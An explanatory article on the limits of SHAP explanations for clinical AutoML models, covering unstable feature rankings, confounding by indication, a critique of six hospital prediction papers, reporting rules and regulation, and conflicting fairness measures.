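In the diabetes data, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. This is a particular concern for AutoML, which may choose one model over another because its AUC is 0.001 higher.

Correlated features are a major cause. If urea and creatinine carry much the same information, chance may decide which one a boosted tree model uses first, and that feature then gets most of the credit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that in this situation no ranking can have all three of these properties:

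- It is faithful, meaning that it matches the model it describes.
- It is stable, meaning that it doesn't change when the team retrains the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order.

The proof starts from the assumption that two equally good models exist, one relying more on urea and the other more on creatinine. A faithful ranking puts urea first for one model and creatinine first for the other, so it isn't stable. Putting the same feature first for both would make the ranking stable but wrong about one of the models. Only declaring a tie avoids both problems, and then the ranking isn't complete.

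Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They don't consider this a fault in SHAP, because each chart may describe its own model correctly. The error is to present one model's ranking as a finding about the disease.

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, tested whether models that perform about equally well rank the same features near the top, using AutoGluon and H2O on 28 datasets. They took the models whose AUC was close to the best and looked for the feature that the largest share of them ranked near the top. In most datasets, nearly all the AutoGluon models shared at least one top-ranked feature. H2O's models agreed much less, although the two tools' best models had almost the same average AUC (0.856 and 0.852).

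The study mostly used permutation importance, so its results may not carry over exactly to SHAP. It also measured importance differently for H2O's neural networks than for H2O's other models, which could account for some of the disagreement. Even so, it shows that a team can often choose between models that perform about equally well but rank features differently. Woźnica and colleagues warn of "x-hacking", or picking the model whose explanation supports the story one wants to tell. A reader who sees only the published chart cannot detect this.

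### Averaging over the leaderboard

One remedy is to average explanations over many good models. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different random seeds and averaging their SHAP values. In their tests, this reduced reversals in the feature ranking to below 1%. Features that carry the same information then get roughly equal values, and the team can report them as tied.

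A free package for H2O users does something similar with an AutoML leaderboard. According to CRAN's *Weighted Mean SHAP and CI for Robust Feature Assessment in ML Grid*, the package calculates each feature's share of the total absolute SHAP values in each model. It averages these shares, giving more weight to models that perform better, and adds a confidence interval to show how much the models differ. Suppose lactate has a share of 50% in one model, 30% in a second and 10% in a third, with AUCs of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. The weighted average is about 30%, and the wide spread would be a reason not to rely heavily on lactate's rank in any one model.

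The weights hardly matter in this example because the AUCs are so similar. They may also do too little to exclude bad models, since a model that guesses at random (an AUC of 0.5) would still get more than half the weight of the best model. The package lets users set a minimum performance, and a team that weights by AUC should do so.

How much averaging changes an explanation depends on the data. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) averaged a different kind of explanation, curves that show how the average prediction changes with one feature. The averaged curves closely matched those of the best AutoML model for data on the energy efficiency of buildings, but clearly differed from them for data on forest fires.

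An average over the leaderboard is useful for studying which features good models tend to use. It can't explain a particular patient's prediction, because it doesn't describe the model that made the prediction. If lactate raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it by the same amount in another, an ensemble that weights them equally would show no effect of lactate, but the average of the unsigned shares could rank lactate first.

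## What feature attributions add on the way to clinical use

A SHAP chart can accurately describe the right model without showing whether anyone should use that model on patients. Deciding that takes further work, which medical papers often call clinical translation. The order of the steps can vary, and attributions help with only some of them.

| Step | What the team has to find out | What attributions can contribute |
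|---|---|---|
| Development | Whether the model has learned something useful from suitable data | Evidence of which columns the model uses, which can expose a faulty one |
| External validation | Whether the model still works in another place or period | No evidence of accuracy, but clues to the cause if performance drops |
| Calibration | Whether predicted risks match the rates at which events occur | No evidence |
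| Study of effects | Whether people make better decisions with the tool, and whether patients benefit | No evidence by themselves, since the charts are part of what the study tests |
| Approval | Whether the tool meets the legal requirements | Part of the documentation |
| Monitoring | Whether the model still works as patients and practice change | A possible early warning |

Castonguay, Hegg-Deloye and colleagues (2026) review diabetes prediction in *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*. They similarly define clinical readiness as external validation, reported calibration, an assessment of clinical usefulness, a place in the clinical workflow, and interpretability for the people who use the model. Of these, a SHAP chart could supply only interpretability.

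SHAP values can also help monitor a model in clinical use. Suppose a laboratory switches its lactate results from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, so that a normal 1 becomes a 9. The average SHAP value for lactate would jump that day, but a drop in accuracy might not show for weeks, until enough patients had died or recovered. A simple check on the lactate column would also catch the change, but the SHAP values would add an estimate of how much it affects the predictions.

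A study of whether attribution charts help doctors has to measure the chart's effect separately from the prediction's. If doctors who see both do better than doctors who see neither, the prediction alone may explain the difference. The study therefore needs a third group that sees the prediction without the chart.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Attributions are most likely to mislead when a reader takes them for causes. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, and its doctors gave a treatment mainly to the severely ill.

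| Patients | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Treated patients died less often than untreated ones, both among the severely ill and among the mildly ill. But overall, 25% of treated patients died, compared with 16% of untreated ones, because most of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with.

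A model that uses only the treatment column predicts a 25% risk for treated patients and 16% for the rest. With the average prediction of 20.5% as the baseline, treatment has a SHAP value of +4.5 percentage points for treated patients. This describes the model accurately. But if severity is the only relevant difference between the patients, the treatment saves lives. Treating all 200 would lead to 35 deaths, and treating none would lead to 50.

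Adding a column for severity helps, though how much depends on the version of SHAP. For example, suppose a model with columns for severity and treatment predicts a 30% risk for a severely ill patient who received the treatment. Interventional SHAP, which fills in an absent feature without regard to the others, attributes +13.5 points to severity and −4 to treatment. When severity is absent, conditional SHAP fills it in from other treated patients, most of whom were severely ill. It attributes +8.25 points to severity and +1.25 to treatment. Treatment still looks harmful under conditional SHAP, even though the model predicts a lower risk with treatment for both severe and mild patients.

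Real hospital tables never record everything that leads a doctor to choose a treatment, so a model rarely has a complete severity column. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion confounding by indication. It does no harm if the hospital only uses the model to decide whom to watch closely, because treated patients there did die more often. It matters once someone uses the chart to choose treatments or practice changes. If the hospital started treating everyone, the model with only the treatment column would predict a 25% risk for every patient, but only 17.5% would die.

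### The timing of blood tests

Columns for laboratory tests, like those for treatments, record doctors' decisions. In 2018, Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied laboratory tests in the records of about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years. For 118 of the 174 tests whose timing and results they could compare, the timing, such as the hour of the day and the gap since the previous test, predicted survival better than the result.

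The likely reason is that a doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is usually worried about the patient. A model can detect signs of that worry even if its data doesn't include the time of the test. Suppose the software fills in every missing lactate value with the average, 1.83. A tree-based model can learn that a lactate of exactly 1.83 means nobody ordered the test, which suggests nobody was worried. The chart would then show a lactate of 1.83 lowering the patient's predicted risk, even though nobody had measured it.

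A prediction based on signs of doctors' worry, such as an order for a lactate test, can be accurate but give those doctors little new information, as with the Epic sepsis model. It can also stop working if the hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone.

### Six papers that follow one sequence

Six AutoML papers from Chinese hospitals, published between November 2025 and September 2026, follow the same sequence. A search algorithm chooses the features and tunes the model. The team compares the chosen features with those picked by LASSO, a regression that shrinks the weights of weak features to zero. It then explains the model with SHAP and builds software where a doctor can enter a patient's values. The papers show what this sequence can support, but not how common their problems are, because they aren't a random sample.

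In *An interpretable AutoML-based prediction model for enteral nutrition intolerance*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients with severe tuberculosis would not tolerate tube feeding. SHAP attributed higher predicted risk to two treatments meant to make feeding easier, a formula that needs less digestion and a tube that bypasses the stomach. For one high-risk patient, the formula added 15 percentage points to the predicted risk.

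Li and colleagues think the likely reason is confounding by indication, since doctors choose these treatments for patients whose digestion is already poor. That is sensible, but they also write that SHAP avoids "spurious correlation interpretations". It can't, because it describes whatever correlations the model has learned. A doctor who saw only the chart might switch the patient to the ordinary formula.

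Gong, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Development of an automated machine learning-based prediction model and interactive tool*, predicted which patients with severe head injuries would receive a blood transfusion. The top SHAP feature was the planned treatment: brain surgery, other surgery, or no surgery. The team recorded this plan before anyone considered a transfusion, so it doesn't reveal whether the patient received one. But doctors decide who gets a transfusion, so the model learned which patients this hospital's doctors transfused, from data that didn't include whether the transfusions helped. Gong and colleagues nonetheless say that using the system promises to reduce unnecessary transfusions.

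Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of a predictive model for the efficacy of enhanced external counterpulsation*, built a model to predict which heart failure patients would improve after a treatment in which inflatable cuffs squeeze the legs and buttocks between heartbeats. All 550 patients completed the treatment, and 60% improved. The researchers propose using the model to choose whom to treat, but the study had no untreated patients for comparison, so nobody can tell who improved because of the treatment.

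Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance of improvement for one patient and 40% for another. If their chances without treatment were 75% and 10%, treatment would add 5 percentage points for the first patient and 30 for the second, so a doctor who followed the model would first treat the patient who benefits less. The top SHAP feature was how far patients could walk in six minutes before treatment, which may only predict who would have done well anyway. Testing this would require a comparison group, preferably from a randomised trial.

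### Rankings that match medical knowledge

Many papers treat a plausible SHAP ranking as a kind of validation. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) make the argument carefully in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, which reports on a working group convened by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Validation has to establish that a system serves its intended purpose, but nobody can list every requirement for a clinical model in advance. Alattal and colleagues argue that explanations let people validate the model directly, by showing that its predictions rest on reliable clinical variables and agree with clinical knowledge.

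Comparing a feature ranking with medical knowledge works better for finding faults than for ruling them out. A conflict gives the team something to investigate, like the asthma effect in the pneumonia models or the brain scan that came too late in the stroke study. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because it is likely even when the model is poor. Clinicians usually choose the columns, and they pick known risk factors. If 18 of 20 columns are known risk factors, a random ranking has a 55% chance of filling the top five places with them.

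Researchers can also easily find a medical reason for a result after seeing it. *Construction and validation of a predictive model for postoperative stent occlusion* (Jiang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts which stents in a large pelvic vein will become blocked within a year. In the results, the risk was lower when more than 20 mm of the stent extended into the vein above and the stent was wider than 14 mm. In the discussion, they call an extension of more than 20 mm harmful because it causes turbulence and damages the lining of the vein. This mechanism sounds reasonable, but it explains the opposite of the reported result.

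Li and colleagues have a similar problem. Before they raise confounding, they explain that the short-peptide formula suits patients with poor digestion and that the ordinary one may cause discomfort. They add that SHAP corroborated the clinical relevance of these factors, although the SHAP values pointed in the opposite direction from their explanation. Formula type looks like a plausible predictor to a reader who sees only its name and rank.

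A plausible SHAP ranking can also hide a fault. *Development and validation of an automatic machine learning-based myocardial contusion prediction model* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which patients with broken ribs have also bruised their hearts. One feature was a score for overall injury severity, which would normally count the heart injury itself. The researchers removed that part of the score so that the model couldn't learn the answer from it. If they had left it in, the score would probably have moved up the SHAP ranking, and few doctors would have objected, since badly injured people are more likely to have bruised hearts. Preventing the error required knowing how the score is calculated.

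Agreement with LASSO adds little more, because LASSO is fitted to the same patients' data and tends to select the same confounded features. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that this agreement isn't external validation, and Yang and colleagues call it only a supplementary check. Li and colleagues treat it as validation and say that LASSO selected every feature in their AutoML model, but their list of the features LASSO selected omits one of the model's eight, a herbal treatment.

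Plausible features still have some value. A model that relies on the biology of a disease may hold up better in a new hospital than one that relies on local habits, such as when nurses draw blood. Testing the model in a new hospital would show whether it does.

### What the six teams tested

The sixth paper, *Development and clinical application of a postoperative complication prognosis prediction model* (Xue, Dong and colleagues, 2026), predicted complications after stomach cancer surgery. It was one of three papers that tested their models on patients from other hospitals.

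| Study | Test patients | AUC | What the paper says about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 219 from a second hospital | 0.88 | Lays a foundation for "actionable clinical insights at the bedside" |
| Zhang and colleagues | 165, split at random from the same two hospitals | 0.93 | A "clinically actionable" tool for choosing patients |
| Jiang and colleagues | 165, split at random from the same seven hospitals | 0.93 | Supports decisions on anticoagulants and stents |
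| Xue and colleagues | 208 from a second hospital | 0.94 | "Effectively overcomes barriers to clinical translation" |
| Gong and colleagues | 191, split at random from the same hospital | 0.91 | A "clinically deployable" system |
| Yang and colleagues | 230 from three other hospitals | 0.95 | A prototype and an "initial step" |

The papers with stronger testing don't consistently make stronger claims. Yang and colleagues did some of the most careful work and made the most modest claim. They repeated their test using only heart injuries confirmed by imaging, which lowered the AUC to 0.92.

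None of the six studied whether the software changed doctors' decisions or helped patients. Xue and colleagues state that they did no formal usability testing, collected no feedback from clinicians, and don't regard the tool as ready for deployment, although they claim in their abstract to have overcome the barriers to translation.

All six papers do report a decision curve analysis, which can look like evidence of benefit. It calculates a model's "net benefit" if doctors acted on every prediction above a threshold:

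net benefit = (true alarms / patients) − (false alarms / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold. At 20%, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true one, and at 50% the two count equally. With a threshold of 50%, Yang and colleagues' model raised 138 true alarms and 19 false ones among 230 patients, for a net benefit of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for treating everyone as if they had a bruised heart. Net benefit is useful for comparing models, but it assumes that doctors follow the model and that acting on a true alarm helps the patient, and a study of effects has to test both assumptions.

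Some of the performance figures are also doubtful. Jiang and colleagues tested their model on 165 patients, 25 with blocked stents and 140 with open ones. But their published sensitivity, specificity and accuracy fit a test in which the model correctly identified 96 of 100 blocked stents and 82 of 140 open ones. Xue and colleagues' figures fit a test with 150 complications, although only 39 of their test patients had one.

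Both teams used SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending real ones, to make up for the small number of events in their data. Xue and colleagues say they applied it only to the training data, but the most likely explanation for the figures is that artificial patients also got into the test data.

The difference matters to a doctor who receives an alarm. Xue and colleagues report that 91% of flagged patients had a complication. With the real number of complications and the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would be about 73%. The same correction would lower the share of flagged patients with a blocked stent in Jiang and colleagues' study from 62% to 29%. The AUCs may be unreliable too. The SHAP charts in these papers couldn't have alerted anyone to the problem, because they don't depend on how many events were counted in the test.

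The charts for individual patients did reveal one problem, through the measurements listed with the explanations rather than the SHAP values. Zhang and colleagues included only patients whose hearts pumped out at least 50% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat, but two of the three patients they use to illustrate SHAP pumped out only 36.3% and 45.2%. A cardiologist could notice this and ask how those patients got into the data.

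Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model could prompt surgeons to revise a stent during the original operation if less than 70% of the vein has reopened, but the model's measurements of reopening come from an ultrasound scan 30 days later. As in the stroke study, a reader who knows when each measurement becomes available can catch the mistake from a list of features alone.

Xue and colleagues draw a different unsupported conclusion from their ranking. Body fat percentage ranked first, and they recommend it as a cheap measure that avoids radiation, even though they calculated it from CT scans. The high rank shows that the model used the CT measurement, but not that a measurement from a cheaper device would work as well.

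### How often teams test their models

Larger reviews also find that testing lags behind. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 studies from 17 specialties, published up to December 2024. Only 16 validated their model externally, and most did not assess calibration. Thirteen or 14 (the review gives both numbers) used an explanation method, nearly always SHAP.

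Models with explanations were not consistently more accurate than models without them. This is expected, since SHAP doesn't change a model's predictions. Waldock and colleagues warn that "transparency is not the same as safety".

Their figures on clinical use are less dependable. They say in one place that 64% of the studies reported only technical performance and in another that 92% did, though either figure is a majority. They also say both that six studies reported how often clinicians used the tool and that none did.

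Most of the 13 diabetes studies that Castonguay and colleagues reviewed included SHAP values or some other measure of which features mattered. But external validation was uncommon, and performance sometimes fell when researchers tried it. Few studies reported calibration, and none shared its full code. Very high AUCs were more common in studies with a higher risk of bias. Only two of the 13 used a fully automated pipeline, however, so the review's findings apply more to diabetes prediction than to AutoML.

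Researchers studying clinical AutoML often seem to claim more than they have shown. In the earlier review of 82 studies, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues found that researchers concluded AutoML was better than conventional methods in 28 studies, but the reported results justified that conclusion in only 11 of them. None of the 82 studies reported on safety and errors in its results.

The imbalance probably exists partly because external validation takes more work than producing a SHAP chart. The chart takes a few lines of code, or none if the AutoML tool draws it automatically. External validation requires another hospital's records, permission to use them, and someone who can match the columns in the two datasets. AutoML has made models and charts much easier to produce, but it has done little to help researchers get data on new patients.

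### Reporting guidelines and regulation

TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., 2024) is a checklist of 27 items that studies of prediction models should report, including where the data came from, how the team handled missing values, how well the model performed, and what the team did about fairness. A paper can report all 27 items even if its model is bad.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's methods were sound. It covers the patients, features, outcome and analysis, with separate questions for building a model and testing it. Artificial patients in a test set would count against a study under analysis, even if its SHAP chart looked plausible.

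The FDA guidance described earlier would probably not exempt Gong and colleagues' software from device regulation, because decisions about transfusion after a severe head injury are often urgent.

A separate US rule, finalized in the winter of 2023–24, requires companies that sell certified patient-record systems to let users see 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, its training data, and any external validation or fairness testing. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements. Hospitals should check whether the rule still applies before relying on it to request this information from a vendor.

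The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. The manufacturer must manage risks, use suitable data, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, include information that helps users explain its output. SHAP values might help meet the last requirement, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method. These rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

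The MHRA treats AI as a medical device in the UK if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Alattal and colleagues recommend choosing a readable model when it performs about as well as a complex one. They compared three kinds of model for predicting heart attacks in artificial records of 10,000 people. The neural network was the hardest to read and the only one that needed a separate explanation method, and it had the lowest AUC, at 0.80. Logistic regression scored 0.90, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.96.

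## What a built-in bias analysis detects and misses

A model with a good overall AUC may still work well for men and badly for women. A bias analysis can show this by splitting the patients into groups and comparing the model's outputs or errors, but a SHAP chart can't, because it doesn't compare predictions with outcomes. Reasonable measures of bias often give conflicting results for the same model, however, and they all depend on the groups and outcomes in the hospital's records.

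### Four measures, one model

Bias reports usually draw on these measures:

| Measure | What should be equal in each group |
|---|---|
| Ratio of flagging rates | The share of patients whom the model flags |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom the model flags |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which is the share of patients without the event whom the model flags |
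| Calibration by group | The rate of events among patients with the same predicted risk |

The ratio of flagging rates is the lower rate divided by the higher one, and it does not account for outcomes. Some tools give a warning if it falls below 0.8, a limit known as the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law. Under this rule, an employer who offers jobs to 25% of women must offer them to at least 20% of men (Kusner and Loftus, in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) argues that the rule covers a very narrow area of law and loses much of its meaning when used as a general limit for models.

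Suppose a model predicts sepsis in two groups of 1,000 patients. Sepsis is twice as common in group A, but the model has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 (80% of 200) | 80 (80% of 100) |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 (10% of 800) | 90 (10% of 900) |
| All flagged | 240 (24%) | 170 (17%) |
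| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 67% | 47% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly, but the ratio of flagging rates is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. The chance of sepsis after an alarm is also 67% in group A and 47% in group B, so a doctor who gives antibiotics after every alarm will treat many more people unnecessarily in group B for each case caught. Two correct bias reports could therefore reach opposite conclusions about this model if they used different measures.

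### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from the different rates of sepsis. The share of flagged patients who have the event is:

sensitivity × event rate / (sensitivity × event rate + false-positive rate × (1 − event rate))

If a model has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in two groups, the share of its alarms that are correct is higher in the group where events are more common, except in extreme cases, such as when the model never raises a false alarm.

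Narrowing the gap between the groups on one measure therefore widens it on another. If the team cut group B's false alarms from 90 to 40 while still catching 80 cases, an alarm would mean a 67% chance of sepsis in both groups. But the false-positive rates would then be 10% in group A and 4.4% in group B, and the ratio of flagging rates would fall to 0.5. If the team instead made the model flag 24% of group B, at least 140 of those 240 alarms would be false, because only 100 patients in the group have sepsis.

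A model that predicts every patient's risk correctly can still fail a bias check that compares the share of cases caught in each group. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, whose risk of sepsis is either 55% or 5%. Group A has 300 high-risk patients and group B has 100. If the model flags all the high-risk patients, it catches 165 of the 200 cases in group A (83%) but only 55 of the 100 in group B (55%), because a larger share of group B's cases occur in low-risk patients.

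Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, considered several ways in which groups can differ. They found that even the best possible model isn't guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of these cases.

The type of gap depends on how the groups differ. If sepsis produces the same test results in both groups but is more common in one, a model that doesn't use group membership will have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both. However, its predicted risks will be too low for the group with more sepsis. If the same test results mean the same risk in both groups, but one group has more high-risk patients, the predicted risks can be right while sensitivity differs.

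Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend a second comparison that adjusts for such differences. In the example with two levels of risk, the team could reweight group A's patients so that 10% count as high-risk, as in group B. Group A's sensitivity would then also be 55%, so the mix of patients explains the whole gap. If a gap remained, patients with the same features might have different risks in the two groups.

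In US census data, differences in people's features generally didn't explain why a model predicting public health insurance coverage performed better for some racial and ethnic groups than others. Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly all groups. Differences in features explained more of the performance gaps when the task was predicting income.

This adjustment can also make a bad model look fair. Suppose a model predicts poorly for anyone with kidney disease, which is much more common in group B. Comparing patients with the same features would show no difference between the groups, although most of the harm would fall on group B. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this and recommend using the adjusted comparison alongside the ordinary one.

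### Choosing a measure for lung cancer screening

Coots, Linn and colleagues argue in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that equalising flagging or error rates across groups can harm every group. Their main example is a lung cancer prediction model that doctors can use to decide who should have a CT scan. Researchers have recommended scanning people whose risk is above 2%, roughly the point where the expected benefits of a scan outweigh its drawbacks, such as invasive tests after a false alarm. The table shows what happens at that cut-off in data from a large screening trial, and which cut-offs would equalise the groups' flagging or error rates.

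| Group | Share above 2% | Share of cancers missed at 2% | Cut-off for equal screening rates | Cut-off for equal shares missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

To screen every group at the same rate as White people, doctors would have to stop scanning Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.6%, who would probably benefit. They would also have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with a risk as low as 1.2%, for whom the expected drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Equalising the share of missed cancers would cause similar problems.

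This argument assumes that the predicted risks are accurate in every group. If the model underestimated risk for Hispanic people, that might be one reason it missed 44% of their cancers, and a lower cut-off for them could be a sensible correction. A team would need to check calibration by group before deciding.

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, agree that equal flagging rates rarely suit medicine. But they consider equalised odds, especially equal sensitivity, the most appropriate measure for screening, because the purpose of screening is to avoid missing disease. If an alarm leads to an invasive procedure, they would also check whether alarms are equally reliable in each group.

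The choice of measure depends on what happens after an alarm. If a nurse only checks on the patient, false alarms do little harm and missed cases matter most. If a surgeon takes a biopsy, false alarms matter much more. AutoML software can calculate every measure, but its patient data doesn't show what doctors will do with the predictions, so someone who knows the ward has to choose.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

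Bias analyses that compare errors treat the outcome column as correct. Label bias means that errors in this column differ between groups, so the model learns the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, software that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex health needs. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically.

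At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

The software didn't use race. It predicted patients' medical costs, which its makers used as a substitute for need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

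An automatic calibration check would have compared predicted costs with actual costs and shown little wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem because they also had diagnoses and test results, and thought to compare the scores with those. They then trained new models on different outcomes. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic illnesses.

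The outcome can also be too narrow. Coots and colleagues describe the Framingham Risk Score, which predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black Americans but didn't cover heart failure, which they develop more often. Doctors who used it as a guide to heart disease in general could have underestimated Black patients' risk.

Clinical outcomes such as sepsis can have the same problem, because hospitals record only diagnosed cases. Suppose 130 patients in group B had sepsis, but doctors recognised only 100 of them. If the model flags 80 of the recognised cases and none of the others, the bias report will show a sensitivity of 80%, although the true figure is 62%. If the model flags some of the unrecognised cases, the report will count them as false alarms. Weerts and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of error from the data alone. The team has to find out how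 the hospital recorded the outcome.

Patients who drop out of the data can cause a similar error. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with a certain condition die within a month in both groups, but half of the survivors in group B go elsewhere for follow-up and disappear from the records. The hospital would record 20 deaths among 60 patients in group B, or 33%. A model that learned this figure would look perfectly calibrated on the hospital's own data but would overestimate the risk for every group B patient with the condition.

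### Missing groups, combined groups and small numbers

The columns that define the groups can also be unreliable. According to *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, fields such as race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status are often missing or wrong in health records, partly because some patients don't disclose them and staff collect them inconsistently. Software can estimate the missing values, but less reliably for race and ethnicity than for age and sex.

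Teams also merge groups. One of Anderson and Visweswaran's datasets had more than a dozen racial categories, which they reduced to Black and non-Black. The non-Black group included White, Vietnamese and Alaska Native patients, and patients who had declined to answer. Merging made the datasets easier to compare, but a model could fail badly for Vietnamese patients without much changing the result for the non-Black group.

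Comparing one characteristic at a time can hide problems in combinations. In this example, the model's sensitivity is 80% for men, women, older patients and younger patients:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or under | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 80% |
| Over 75 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 80% |
| All ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Separate checks by sex and by age would show no difference, even though the model misses three times as many deaths among older women as among older men.

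Checking every combination of attributes can leave few deaths in each group. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so a test set with 300 deaths would have an average of seven or eight in each. Even a group with 30 deaths would give an imprecise result. If the model flagged 24 of them, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. If it flagged 240 out of 300, the interval would run from about 75% to 84%. A report that gave only "80%" for both groups would suggest that the model was equally sensitive in each, which the data can't establish.

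Small groups can also make a fair model look biased. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% in each of ten groups, with 30 deaths per group. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 20 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured sensitivities. A tool that reports only the largest gap will therefore tend to exaggerate the differences. Weerts and colleagues recommend that AutoML tools warn users when there are too few patients to support a comparison. Collecting more data from small groups would help, but they caution against overburdening people who are already marginalised.

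### Why a small SHAP value for race doesn't show fairness

Tiny bars for race and sex in a SHAP chart don't show that a model treats everyone alike, because other features can carry the same information. The same is true if the model doesn't use race or sex at all. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls leaving out a protected characteristic "fairness through unawareness" and notes that it fails when other features can stand in for the missing one.

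Suppose a model flags every patient who has seen a specialist in the past year and uses no other feature. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B have seen one, the ratio of flagging rates is 0.5, even though group membership has a SHAP value of exactly zero. Less obvious features can also reveal group membership. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

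In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Race had an average SHAP value of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education, but the ratio of flagging rates by race was 0.564. They suggest that race affected the predictions through other features. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in income, which the ratio doesn't take into account, so it isn't proof of unfair treatment. The example still shows that flagging rates can differ widely between racial groups even when race has a tiny SHAP value.

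When a table includes race, SHAP may divide the credit between race and related features, such as postcode. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the result can be technically correct but misleading about the source of discrimination.

Checking the SHAP rank of a suspected stand-in is also unreliable. Suppose the team worries that a model uses postcode as a substitute for ethnicity, and postcode is strongly correlated with a harmless feature of similar importance. Caraker and colleagues proved that an audit of a single model then has close to an even chance of flagging postcode, because retraining can reverse the order of the two features. Three independent checks of this kind would have only about a one in eight chance of all being right. The remedy is again to average SHAP values over many models.

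A large SHAP value for race doesn't prove unfairness either. If the same test results mean different risks in two groups, a model that leaves out group membership will be badly calibrated for at least one of them. According to Coots and colleagues, supporters of including race say it makes decisions more accurate for all groups, while critics say it treats race as a biological fact and entrenches inequality. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared emergency-department models with and without race. It warns that including race could lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission, and suggests that race may be better used to check a model than to make its predictions.

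### Asking the software to make the model fair

Some AutoML systems search for a model that is both accurate and fair. One approach sets a limit, such as a gap in sensitivity of no more than 2 percentage points, and picks the most accurate model that meets it. Another shows the user the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Suppose the most accurate model has an AUC of 0.80 and a gap of 12 points, while another has an AUC of 0.79 and a gap of 3. A team that saw both might choose the second, but a limit of 2 points would exclude it. Weerts and colleagues think showing the trade-offs is more useful, because people often change their minds about what fairness requires as a project develops.

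They think such systems could let a team try many measures without having to keep up with technical research, and could prevent common testing mistakes. In one study they describe, tuning ordinary models with a fairness limit worked at least as well as using algorithms designed for fairness.

But they conclude that "fairness cannot be automated". AutoML mainly covers choosing and tuning models, and unfairness can enter before or after that. For example, a city could use machine learning to find people who cheat on welfare claims, or people who are entitled to welfare but haven't claimed it. Adjusting the fraud model would not reveal that the other project might have done more good. In a hospital, the corresponding decisions include what to predict and what to offer patients after an alarm.

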